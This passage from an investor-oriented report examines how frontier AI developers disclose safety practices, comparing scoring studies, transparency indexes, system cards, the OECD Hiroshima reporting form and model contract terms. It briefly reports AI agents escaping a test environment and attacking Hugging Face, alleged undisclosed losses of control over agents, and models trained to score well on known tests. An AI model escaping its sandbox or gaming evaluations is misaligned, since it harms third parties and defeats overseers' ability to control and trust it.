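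Kierans and colleagues also cite research on nuclear security, based partly on work with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that good governance records could improve access to insurance and financing. The comparison is encouraging, but nuclear operators have worked under close regulation for decades, and American law caps their liability for accidents. Lenders to a nuclear plant also know roughly what a good record looks like, while investors in a frontier developer have much less to compare a record with. Records can also hurt a developer in court, where a report showing that it knew of a flaw and released the model anyway would be valuable evidence against it. Documentation therefore protects a developer best if the developer also acts on what it finds.

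### Have investors paid for safety?

There appears to be no public record of a developer raising money at a higher price, or on better terms, because of what it disclosed about its safety practices. If investors rewarded good practices, there should be such cases. There is also no known case of an investor cutting its price or demanding new terms because a developer gave poor answers about testing or safeguards. Most negotiations are confidential, so cases of either kind may exist.

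The best-documented investor reaction to a safety-related disclosure was negative. OpenAI says many investors avoided its recent funding rounds because of its structure, which existed partly so that a nonprofit board could put safety ahead of profit. These investors cared about what OpenAI disclosed, but they saw the restraint on profit as a defect.

Valuations are hard to interpret as evidence of how investors view safety. Three months after the Pentagon's decision, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, up from $380 billion in February, according to SAN. Investors might have admired its refusal, ignored it, or disliked it but wanted the shares anyway. Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown from $10 billion to $47 billion in about a year, which is enough to explain a large increase. OpenAI's reported valuation was also much higher in the months after its agents attacked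 Hugging Face than in February, but nobody knows what investors would have paid without the attack.

SAN suggested that Anthropic's share sale would show whether safety raises or lowers a company's value. Investors valued Anthropic at over $2 trillion when it listed in November, but that figure reflects their views on revenue, growth and everything else about the company. A better test would be how the share price moves on a day when the only important news is about safety. Investors could now try this with Anthropic, but not with a private company, which has no daily share price.

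Rolfes's comments suggest how a professional values a developer. He called misbehaving AI a real investment risk that could lead to lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments and lost trust. He wanted Anthropic's prospectus to cover safety incidents, governance, testing and monitoring, and to say whether stronger safeguards could delay products. But when Morningstar asked what would justify a $2 trillion valuation, he named durable revenue, wider profit margins, customers who stay and free cash flow. He ended by listing gross margin, the number of users, how many pay, and the cost of serving them.

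An investor with limited time would understandably ask about margins before safety. Rolfes cited a projection of $190 billion to $200 billion in revenue for 2028, so one percentage point of gross margin would be worth about $2 billion a year. The hypothetical safety risk used earlier to illustrate materiality had an expected cost of $0.8 billion a year, less than half a point of margin. Rolfes is one analyst, and safety could still affect his estimates indirectly through customers' trust. But his answers suggest how an investor can discuss safety seriously without factoring it into the price.

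### Are warnings of catastrophe candor or marketing?

Developers also volunteer warnings that their technology could cause a catastrophe. In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published such warnings within the same two weeks that they launched new models and filed confidentially to go public, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026). *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus, which became public in October, lists "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" alongside more usual warnings. A prospectus is required, but a company has considerable freedom in how it describes its risks.

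Amodei and other heads of AI developers present their warnings as sincere. The strongest support for their sincerity comes from people with less commercial interest in AI. In May 2023 two of the most cited researchers in the field, Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, and Yoshua Bengio, a university professor, signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei and Sam Altman signed it too. OpenAI's warnings also go back to at least 2019, before it had a popular product to promote.

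Skeptics see a commercial motive. In their book *The AI Con* (2025), Emily Bender and Alex Hanna treat predictions of doom as another form of hype, because they make the products seem immensely powerful. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to win regulations that would favor it. Bender and Hanna's argument is about impressing customers, investors and the press, while Sacks was concerned with the effect on lawmakers.

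Anthropic's prospectus fits poorly with the claim that warnings of extinction help sell shares. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who takes existential risk from AI seriously, complained that the company mentioned it only briefly and played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. He thought Anthropic was trying to sound as much like a normal company as possible. If Anthropic believed that talk of extinction raised its share price, it would probably have given the subject more space.

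A third reading is that lawyers write these passages to protect the company. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, noted that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. David Hsu of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School suggested that this filing was unusual because Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race toward more autonomous AI while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety. Both can be right, since a company can describe an extraordinary danger in a routine legal disclosure.

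In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the company said much less about the risks to everyone else. This also fits the protective reading, since shareholders can sue over a misleading prospectus and lawyers write it with them in mind. Chakravorti wants a second document addressed to the public.

Motives are hard to separate because an executive can believe a warning that the lawyers also want in the document and the sales team finds useful. Investors can judge how informative a warning is without knowing the motive behind it. A statement that advanced AI could threaten humanity applies equally to all frontier developers, so it doesn't help investors choose among them. Anthropic also described an incident in September 2025 in which, by its account, Chinese state-sponsored hackers used its coding tool against about 30 targets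 and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic had already published that account, so it lost little by including it, but an investor could ask what the company had changed since then and whether the same attack would still work.

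## How good and how comparable the disclosures are

An investor who wants to compare developers' safety practices needs disclosures that pass five tests.

### Five tests of a disclosure

A developer might write in an offering memorandum that it rigorously tests its models for biological risk. It could instead write that in March 2026 an outside laboratory asked version 3.2 of its model 200 questions about handling viruses, with the safeguards switched off, and that the model answered 120 correctly, while virologists averaged 80. It could add that the model exceeded the developer's own level of concern in two of the five other biology tests the developer ran that month, and that the laboratory will confirm the results to any investor who asks.

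The longer statement is specific. It gives a practice and a result, so a reader knows what would make it false. It is dated, so a reader can tell when the test took place and which model version it covered. It is complete about bad results, because it includes how many tests the developer ran and which ones went badly. An outsider can check it by calling the laboratory.

The fifth test is whether another developer uses the same units. If a competitor asks its own model the same 200 questions under the same conditions, an investor can compare the two scores. Otherwise the investor can compare the model only with the virologists.

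Shared units are hard to achieve because two developers could use the same questions but score the answers differently, and so report very different results for equally capable models. For example, a question might list five statements, several of which may be true. If only one is true and the model has to pick it, guessing succeeds 20 percent of the time. If the model has to mark all five correctly as true or false, guessing succeeds once in 32 tries, or about 3 percent of the time.

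Failure rates for safeguards can also be hard to compare. If a safeguard fails in 5 percent of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Two developers could therefore report 5 percent and 40 percent for the same safeguard, depending on whether they measure failure per attempt or over ten attempts.

### Are private documents likely to be better?

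No one appears to have systematically studied what developers tell investors or partners in private, so the evidence on quality comes from public documents. Private documents are probably better on some of the five tests and worse on others.

Documents in data rooms and written answers to due diligence questions are probably more specific and easier to date than public documents, because companies share them in confidence and investors can ask follow-up questions.

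Private documents probably report bad results less completely than public ones. When a developer publishes a flattering test result, outside researchers, competitors and former employees can point out what is missing. Few people see a pitch deck, and most of them can't discuss it publicly. Private documents are probably also harder to compare, because a developer writes new ones for each funding round, and two investors in the same round may ask different questions and get different answers.

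Confidential disclosures aren't necessarily detailed. In early 2026, OpenAI privately claimed to have "industry-leading" safeguards, which was no more specific than its public statements at the time.

### Mentioning a risk and describing it

Many large companies don't mention AI risks at all. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied the world's 100 largest listed companies and 100 drawn at random from the next 900. They collected 539 public documents, used a language model to match passages to 24 AI risks, and had people check every classification. They counted a company as acknowledging a risk if it recognized that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response.

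Despite this low bar, 32 of the 100 largest companies acknowledged none of the 24 risks. Among the largest 1,000, the estimated share was 62 percent (95 percent confidence interval: 54 to 70 percent). Discrimination was the most commonly acknowledged risk. Only four of the 100 largest acknowledged dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks or help develop weapons.

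Thirteen of the 100 largest companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba, develop general-purpose models. Eleven of the 13 acknowledged discrimination, but only two acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that acts against the goals of its designers or users. OpenAI and Anthropic were not in the sample because neither was publicly listed when the researchers drew it in December 2025.

Saeri and colleagues also compared these results with a survey in which 272 experts rated the severity of each risk. The correlation between severity and acknowledgment was −0.16, with a confidence interval from −0.54 to 0.28. The interval is too wide to tell whether companies mention the worst risks less often or slightly more often, but the data give no sign that companies prioritize them.

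Seventy-one of the 100 largest companies described something they do to reduce AI risks, but they rarely connected it to a particular risk. A reader who learns that a company has an AI ethics committee can't tell which danger the committee is supposed to prevent, or judge whether it is enough. The study covers only public documents, so it may miss risks that companies manage but don't discuss. Of the 173 companies that received an email inviting them to correct or add to the record, 16 replied.

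Investors in listed American companies can also read the annual Form 10-K, in which a company must describe its most significant risks. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 of these reports for terms such as "machine learning". The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risk factors rose from 4 percent for 2020 to 43 percent for 2024. These mentions averaged only 2.7 sentences per company for 2024.

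The researchers classified 444 of those sentences by hand, drawn from 50 companies that included the ten largest American technology companies. Two people labeled each sentence independently and agreed in 82 to 95.5 percent of cases, depending on the category. Companies wrote most about legal risks, such as new regulation, and about falling behind competitors. None of the 50 disclosed a risk from dangerous AI capabilities.

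Much of the wording was generic. Meta, for example, warned that there could be "no assurance" that AI would improve its products. The largest technology companies also tended to attribute harm to misuse by others and rarely acknowledged their own role in building the systems. The researchers didn't measure how common boilerplate was, so this is their reading of a small sample.

A 10-K is mandatory, the SEC can review it, and investors can sue over false statements in it. If companies still write generic disclosures under those conditions, a private developer that borrows the format for an offering memorandum will probably do the same unless an investor asks for more.

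### Promises and evidence

Frontier developers write much more about serious risks in their safety frameworks than most companies do in their annual reports. But these frameworks are mostly promises, and investors need to know how precise the promises are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A criterion earned 0 percent if the developer didn't mention it, 50 percent if it was addressed moderately, and 100 percent if the framework met the highest standard. One researcher gave each initial score and others reviewed it.

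Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A developer that copied the best passage any company had written on each criterion would score 54 percent, which is three times the median but still well short of fully meeting the benchmark.

The frameworks were not specific enough. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk the company would accept, for example as the probability of a given number of deaths or amount of damage. Developers instead used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how they would measure them. For important decisions, such as pausing development, most wrote that they "may consider" an action or would act "as appropriate", which makes it hard for an outsider to show that a company has broken its promise.

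Investors also need to know which version of a framework they are reading. Some developers weakened their commitments in later versions without publishing a list of changes. xAI's draft framework had specific thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. Its Grok 4 model, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds in cybersecurity tests. An investor who saw only the final framework would not have known that xAI had removed thresholds its model exceeded.

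Low scores are unsurprising because the benchmark is deliberately ambitious and the industry has managed these risks for only a few years. Anthropic's score of 34 percent is for a version of its framework that the company replaced in February 2026.

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models, share information about dangers and protect model weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions to look for evidence that the companies had kept them. A company got a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the question described.

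The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The companies had mostly not promised to publish evidence, so a zero could mean that a company had broken its commitment or that it had kept it without saying so publicly.

Companies averaged 92 percent on labeling AI-generated sound and images, largely because the half that made no models for generating them received full marks. The questions were vague enough that two scorers agreed on only 76 percent of the answers before discussing them. With about half of the answers positive, they would have agreed about half the time by chance.

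The weakest area was the security of model weights, which matters a great deal to investors because the weights are a company's most valuable asset and could be stolen. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 percent in their summary but 22.9 percent in their results. The lower figure must be closer, because no company scored above 66.7 percent, so the average can't be above 20.8 percent with only five companies scoring points. The error is small, but it is a reason for investors to check a score before relying on it.

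*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) searches companies' own documents for passages relevant to each safety and security measure in the draft European code, and lists the measures with fewer than three relevant quotations. This helps show whether a practice has any precedent in the industry, and an investor could use the quotations as models for a request. But a quotation proves only that a company has written about a practice. Vague quotations count as matches too, so the mapping is little help in judging the quality of disclosures.

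### The two main indexes

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers each year, out of 100, on how much they reveal about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Developers tended to disclose the results of tests for capabilities and risks, but often not enough about their methods for anyone to repeat the tests. Few developers involved third parties, and few reported whether the test questions had appeared in a model's training data, which would inflate its score.

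The yearly averages aren't directly comparable, because the index doesn't cover the same companies every year. xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. The other eleven companies averaged about 45, still well below the previous year's 58.

Seven of the 13 companies submitted their own reports for the index, and researchers wrote the other six from public information, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). A company that submits its own report may get credit for information that researchers would have missed. The index covers one flagship model per company. For OpenAI, the December 2025 index covered o3, although the company had released GPT-5 in August, so investors were reading about an older model.

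For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, had seven outside experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The experts used public documents, news articles and a survey of the companies. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

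Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index didn't suit its approach. It publishes models that anyone can download and modify, so it can't monitor or block misuse the way a company running its model on its own servers can. That is a fair objection to some of the indicators, but Mistral can still test its models for dangerous capabilities before release and report the results. Doing so may matter more for Mistral because it can't recall a model after release.

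Four companies appear in the index, the study of safety frameworks and the study of the White House commitments.

| Company | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | AI Safety Index (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |

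The ranking is fairly consistent, with Anthropic and OpenAI in the top two places in every column, but the scores themselves vary. OpenAI could truthfully tell investors that independent researchers gave it 83 percent, while a critic could quote 33 percent. The two scores measure different things over different periods, and neither is the probability that the company's models are safe. An investor who sees a score in a pitch deck should ask what the researchers measured and when.

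### Two system cards side by side

The system cards that developers use to report test results vary widely in depth and detail, even between models from the same company. This is partly why Stelling, Murray and colleagues decided against scoring them.

Biological misuse is a good subject for comparing disclosures, since both Anthropic and OpenAI treat it as one of the most serious risks. Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI published its card for GPT-5 only three months later. The two companies reached similar conclusions, though both have since released newer models and may have changed their tests.

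Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the company's threshold for helping people with weapons, and added stronger safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence that GPT-5's reasoning model had reached the "High" level, but treated the model as if it had. An investor can't conclude from these similar decisions that the two models were about equally dangerous, because the tests described in their system cards differed in almost every respect.

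| | Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 | OpenAI's card for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making or obtaining, and using, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Meaningful help for novices, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating known biological or chemical threats |
| Model version | Several versions from different stages of training | The reasoning model, one of several models within GPT-5 |
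| Safeguards during the test | Off for people who used the model in the main trial | Off for at least some tests |
| Who ran it | Anthropic, with outside participants and graders | OpenAI, with additional tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Main form of the result | How well people planned with and without the model | How many questions the model answered correctly |

In Anthropic's main trial, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who could also use Opus 4 scored 63 percent, about 2.5 times as much. OpenAI relied mainly on sets of questions about laboratory work and biological threats. The two kinds of results can't be converted into each other, because a model could answer many questions correctly and still be bad at guiding a beginner, or the reverse.

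The thresholds also differ in ways that affect the conclusion. Anthropic's threshold covers nuclear weapons and the use of a weapon, while OpenAI's covers the creation of biological and chemical threats. OpenAI compares its model with the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so help that people could already get from older chatbots still counts toward the threshold. This makes the threshold easier to reach than if OpenAI compared each model with its predecessor.

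Which model version was tested matters particularly to business customers. GPT-5 in ChatGPT passed each request to one of several models, so a result for the reasoning model doesn't necessarily apply to every answer a user gets. Anthropic tested versions from before training ended, so an investor would have to take its word that the final version wasn't more capable.

Testing a model with its safeguards off is the right way to measure what it could do for someone who steals it or gets around its refusals. It doesn't show how much help an ordinary user would get. Both companies also described their safeguards, but how strong a safeguard appears depends on how hard the testers tried to break it, and each company used its own testers and methods.

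An investor may still be able to compare the two companies on one measure, because both used virology questions written by SecureBio. The investor could ask each company for its score on those questions, the scoring rule, the model version, and whether the model could search the web. If the scoring rule and web access matched, the investor could compare the scores without either company running a new test.

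Even when developers publish comparable figures, those figures are self-reported. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), independent testing does not always confirm what developers report, and the leading laboratories are disclosing less.

### Do good scores reward good writing?

Critics of these studies can argue that a developer with a skilled policy team will outscore one with better engineers but worse documents. The rankings partly support this. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind for its safety framework, although the Future of Life Institute graded Google DeepMind higher overall. Stelling, Murray and colleagues explain that Meta made more explicit commitments on paper, while Google DeepMind used more discretionary language.

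G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, came third in SaferAI's study, ahead of Google DeepMind and Microsoft. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write G42's framework. Its advice may have made G42 safer, but the result also suggests that a company can raise its score considerably by writing its framework with the criteria in mind.

A company can also break its written commitments. Stelling, Murray and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, although its framework had committed it to sharing test results. Their method gives credit for the commitment and doesn't deduct points for breaking it. It also doesn't measure whether a threshold is sensible, so a developer could score well with a precise threshold set so high that no model would reach it in time.

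The researchers reply that a framework is supposed to let outsiders hold a company to account, so a company with excellent practices and a vague framework has failed at something important. This is persuasive for an investor, who can't see the practices either, but less so as an argument that high-scoring companies are safer. Document scores are more useful for identifying a developer that has promised too little than one that is careful.

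An alternative is to test the models directly. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, including when users try common tricks to get around a refusal. A developer can't improve its score by rewriting a policy. The same tests apply to every model, so the results have the common units that system cards lack.

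But refusals are only part of safety. A developer could score well on the index despite having poor security against theft or no plan for halting a release. It could also train a model to do well on known tests. The index covers models that customers can use, so it would not have detected a problem with OpenAI's experimental agents before they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

Document scores did not predict that attack either. The Future of Life Institute had ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment only days earlier, citing its broad set of tests and its work with outside testers. The grade was only a C+, and one incident can't discredit an index. But the reviewers were judging what OpenAI had disclosed, and California alleges that most of the company's earlier losses of control over agents were not public at the time. If that is true, better scoring would not have helped, because the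 reviewers' documents did not include the bad results.

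## Standard questions, reporting forms and contract terms

An investor or partner can ask for results that a developer keeps to itself, which better scoring can't reveal. Without any new law, investors can ask every developer the same questions, collect the answers on a common form, and write the most important answers into a contract so that a false one has consequences.

### Questionnaires for investors

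Alphinity and CSIRO's *The intersection of Responsible AI and ESG* (2024) is a guide for investors by an Australian fund manager and Australia's national science agency. ESG stands for the environmental, social and governance factors that some investors consider alongside profit. The guide draws on work with 28 companies, according to *Integrating ESG and AI* (2024). CSIRO explains that an investor first uses a list of 27 AI uses in nine sectors to judge how much AI matters to a company, then checks ten indicators of how the company governs AI. Finally, the investor looks more closely at specific risks. Alphinity's *A Responsible AI Framework for Investors* presents the guide as a way to put Australia's eight AI ethics principles into practice.

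This approach suits a fund that owns shares in banks, retailers and mining companies, each of which uses AI for a few known purposes. A frontier developer sells a model that people can use for almost anything, so its worst risks aren't confined to one sector. The ethics principle most relevant to severe risk is reliability and safety, which calls for AI systems to work reliably for their intended purpose. A model can meet this standard for nearly all its users and still help one of them build a weapon. An investor in a frontier developer would benefit from adding questions about dangerous capabilities, theft of model weights and loss of control.

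The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) shows one way to phrase standard questions. The institute asked developers whether the released version of their flagship model was the same one that went through the final safety tests. Developers could answer "yes", "no, but the changes are described in the model's documentation", or "no, and the changes are not described". OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI all chose yes. OpenAI added that it had tested an earlier version and then confirmed the automated results on the final one. Any tests that relied on people may therefore have covered only the earlier version, and an investor could not have known this from the "yes" alone. Fixed options make answers comparable, but a questionnaire also needs a comment box for exceptions like this.

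When the Future of Life Institute asked about outside testing before release, OpenAI named the American and British AI safety institutes and three private evaluators. Another developer preferred not to name the organizations involved. An investor who has signed a confidentiality agreement can press for the names.

Each question should also offer "we did not test for this" as an answer. Without that option, an investor couldn't tell whether a company got a bad result or never ran the test.

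### The Hiroshima reporting form

In 2023 the G7 produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima code. In February 2025 the OECD launched a form on which developers could report how they follow it. One aim was to "facilitate transparency and comparability", as Brookings notes. The first round produced 25 reports, according to OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

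The blank form, OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections. Developers must answer yes or no to one question, on whether they use incident reports to help identify risks, and answer the others in their own words. The table shows some of the questions alongside the answers in OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025).

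| Subject of the question | OpenAI's answer, April 2025 | What an investor would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Use of incident reports to identify risks | Yes | How many reports, and what OpenAI changed because of them |
| Metrics for evaluating risk, and their caveats | Types of metric, such as how often the company flags outputs | The figures |
| Testing in secure environments | Restricted access, audit logs and monitoring for certain types of testing | Whether a model could reach the internet from inside |
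| Sharing information about incidents | Yes, "when appropriate" | A definition of an incident, and a deadline |
| Governance of AI risk | Review by senior leaders, oversight by a board committee and, "in certain circumstances", review by the Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft | Which circumstances |

The last answer shows that the Deployment Safety Board still existed in April 2025, although it apparently did not review every release. In its answer on secure testing, OpenAI mostly described keeping unauthorized people out and preventing leaks of sensitive material. Fifteen months later, its agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

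OpenAI reported that more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, speaking 45 languages, had tried to make its GPT-4o model misbehave. These figures measure effort, and an investor would also want to know how often the testers succeeded.

Some answers mainly refer readers to other material. Asked about joint research on AI safety, OpenAI referred readers to its answer on labeling AI-generated content. This was probably a mistake, since OpenAI had described its safety research elsewhere, but nobody corrected it. The OECD doesn't review or verify submissions before publishing them. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) refers readers to the company's Transparency Hub in 36 of its 39 answers, sometimes with a sentence or two of explanation. Anthropic can update that website at any time, so the filing is a poor record of what the company said on a given date.

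According to Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, the OECD's own analysis found that the reports varied widely, partly because the form was so unstructured. OECD (2026) announced a second version in May 2026, after a pilot with organizations from seven countries. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* replaces many of the open questions with checkboxes. A developer can indicate whether it isolates its test environments from outside networks, restricts their internet access, and keeps the ability to interrupt an agent. A question on controls for agents includes the option "not currently implemented". Developers must also describe how they decide when a severe risk becomes unreasonable, though a company without formal thresholds may describe its decision process instead.

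Investors can compare ticked boxes much more easily than essays, but a tick records only that a practice exists. A developer whose agents had repeatedly got past its internet restrictions could tick the same box as one whose restrictions had always held. Developers may even describe their approach to the security of testing in general terms instead of ticking boxes.

The OECD's reporting form does not seem to have been written for investors. One question lists 12 groups that might have access to a developer's channels for reporting incidents, including business customers, cloud suppliers and the media, but not shareholders. Developers also can't include confidential information in their reports, because the OECD publishes them in full. An investor could ask the developer to file the public form each year and to supply a private annex with the figures that support each ticked answer.

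The OECD published newer reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere on 2 October 2026. Mistral pledged to complete the new form, but the OECD's list had no Mistral report as of its latest entry, on 19 November.

### Forms for test results and for smaller developers

For test results, investors could use a narrower standard called STREAM, which lists what a developer should report about each chemical or biological test of a model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checks three published model reports against it. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test, and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 at most 11 of 23. All three developers used versions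 of the same virology test but reported on it differently. An investor could ask for the specific items missing from a report, and the developer would usually have them already.

Smaller developers may have no safety framework to show. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for companies whose models are well behind the leading ones. A company fills in score limits on cheap public tests, such as a multiple-choice test on laboratory protocols on which human experts score 79 percent. As long as its models stay below every limit and it doesn't train them specially on chemical or biological data, the company only has to keep testing, publish the scores with each release, and consult an outside auditor every three to six months.

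Stricter rules apply once a model reaches a limit. The company must run fuller tests at least every six months, and whenever a model is trained with four times as much effective computing power as the last one tested. It must halt frontier development if it can't confirm within four weeks of starting those tests that its security matches the model's capabilities. An outside organization audits compliance every year.

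An investor could copy these deadlines into a contract almost unchanged, but would need to take more care with the template's reference scores. Those scores come from models released in 2024, and even a modest developer's models may now exceed them. METR also cautions that the stricter rules may not be adequate for the most advanced developers.

### How contract terms work together

MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025) reports the OECD's finding that smaller developers tend to share safety information directly in their agreements with clients. An investor can likewise write a developer's most important answers into its contract, such as a statement that the developer's filters against biological weapons run on every conversation with its models.

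The fund first has the developer repeat the claim in the purchase agreement as a representation. The developer is then liable if the claim is false on the day of signing, and usually has to confirm it at closing, when the money changes hands. The developer's lawyers may try to add "to the company's knowledge", which would excuse an error that its executives didn't know about. If the fund accepts those words, it should insist that the head of safety's knowledge counts too.

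Next, the developer lists the exceptions in a disclosure schedule attached to the agreement. It isn't liable for anything it lists there, so it has a strong reason to look for exceptions before it signs. Anthropic had such an exception. Its filters did not run on 133 million chats with its contractors between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic published this in August 2026. If it had given investors the example representation in its February 2026 funding round, it would have had to list the contractors in the schedule or make a false statement.

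Representations and schedules describe the present and the past, so the fund also needs a covenant to cover the period after closing, such as a promise to keep the filters on and to tell investors before turning them off for any group of users.

An incident-notice clause covers events that the developer didn't plan. It has to specify which events require notice, the deadline and who receives the notice. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include large developers, recommends "notifying partners of significant incidents" for one class of openly released models. If a contract used the word "significant", the parties would likely argue during an incident about whether it qualified. A clause that covers any unauthorized access by a model to another company's systems would be easier to apply.

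Finally, the contract needs a remedy for false representations. If the fund discovers one before closing, it can usually refuse to pay. After closing, it can claim damages, but the agreement may cap the amount and set a deadline for claims. The parties can also agree on other consequences, such as an outside investigation paid for by the developer.

None of the private documents described earlier is a stock purchase agreement, so they can't show whether any investor in a frontier developer has obtained a safety covenant. The public examples of binding safety terms come from other kinds of agreement. OpenAI's 2019 partnership agreement required investors to accept that the mission came first, which protected the company rather than its investors. The agreements behind OpenAI's 2025 restructuring require it to publish annual reports on progress toward its mission. Not For Private Gain (2026),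 a campaign that opposed the original restructuring plan, sees early signs that OpenAI's nonprofit is not exercising the oversight those agreements intended, and warns that the nonprofit may lack the staff and access to do so. The warning also applies to investors, because a fund that obtains a covenant needs someone with the time and expertise to check compliance.

### Rewriting "industry-leading safeguards"

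OpenAI refers to "industry-leading safeguards" in the passage on mental-health lawsuits in the document that CNBC saw. This phrase fails all five tests of a good disclosure. A testable statement would specify the safeguards, the version of ChatGPT they protected, who tested them and when, and how often they failed.

The following draft is an illustration only. The laboratory, the dates and all the figures are invented, and lawyers would need to add definitions.

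| Term | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Representation | In March 2026, Laboratory X held 2,000 simulated conversations with the version of ChatGPT then available to adults in the United States. In each one, the simulated user expressed suicidal intent. Three clinicians independent of the company judged ChatGPT's replies harmful in 14 conversations, using the scoring guide in Annex 1. Except as listed in Schedule A, the company did not run or commission any other test of these safeguards in the previous 12 months. |
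| Disclosure schedule | Schedule A: In January 2026 the company ran 500 conversations of more than 50 messages each. Clinicians judged the replies harmful in 31. |
| Covenant | The company will have Laboratory X repeat the March test every quarter, and before it weakens a safeguard. It will send investors each result within 10 business days. |
| Incident notice | The company will notify investors within 5 business days if a test finds more than 20 harmful conversations in 2,000, or if it turns off a safeguard listed in Annex 2 for any group of users. |
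| Remedy | If the company omits or falsifies a report and does not correct it within 10 business days, investors may withhold their next payment and appoint an independent reviewer at the company's expense. |

ChatGPT failed in 0.7 percent of the conversations in the main test but in 6.2 percent of the long ones. The gap is plausible because OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Without the schedule, the developer could have shown investors only the 0.7 percent figure.

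The word "industry-leading" no longer appears. To keep it, OpenAI would have to name its competitors and have the laboratory run the same conversations through their chatbots. This is feasible because anyone can use those chatbots.

The notice clause is triggered by a number, so the parties have to allow for chance. If ChatGPT's true failure rate stayed at 0.7 percent, a test of 2,000 conversations would still find more than 20 failures about 5 percent of the time. Over four quarterly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

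1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19,

or nearly one in five. If the true rate doubled to 1.4 percent, a single test would trigger the notice about 93 percent of the time. The clause would therefore catch most serious deterioration, at the price of an occasional false alarm. That is acceptable if an alarm leads only to a notice, but it would be unfair if each one cost the developer money. For this reason, the remedy in the draft applies to missing or false reports and not to bad results.

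The draft covers only users in distress because that was the subject of OpenAI's passage. Experimental agents would need a separate representation, for example that no agent had reached a system outside its test environment in the past year except in the cases listed in a schedule. If California is right about how often OpenAI lost control of its agents, that schedule could have had dozens of entries.

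### Leverage, damages, secrecy and candor

A developer offered more money than it needs can turn away an investor who asks for such terms. If investors offer three times what the developer wants to raise, the developer can fill the round without a group that insists on safety terms, unless that group controls more than two-thirds of the money on offer.

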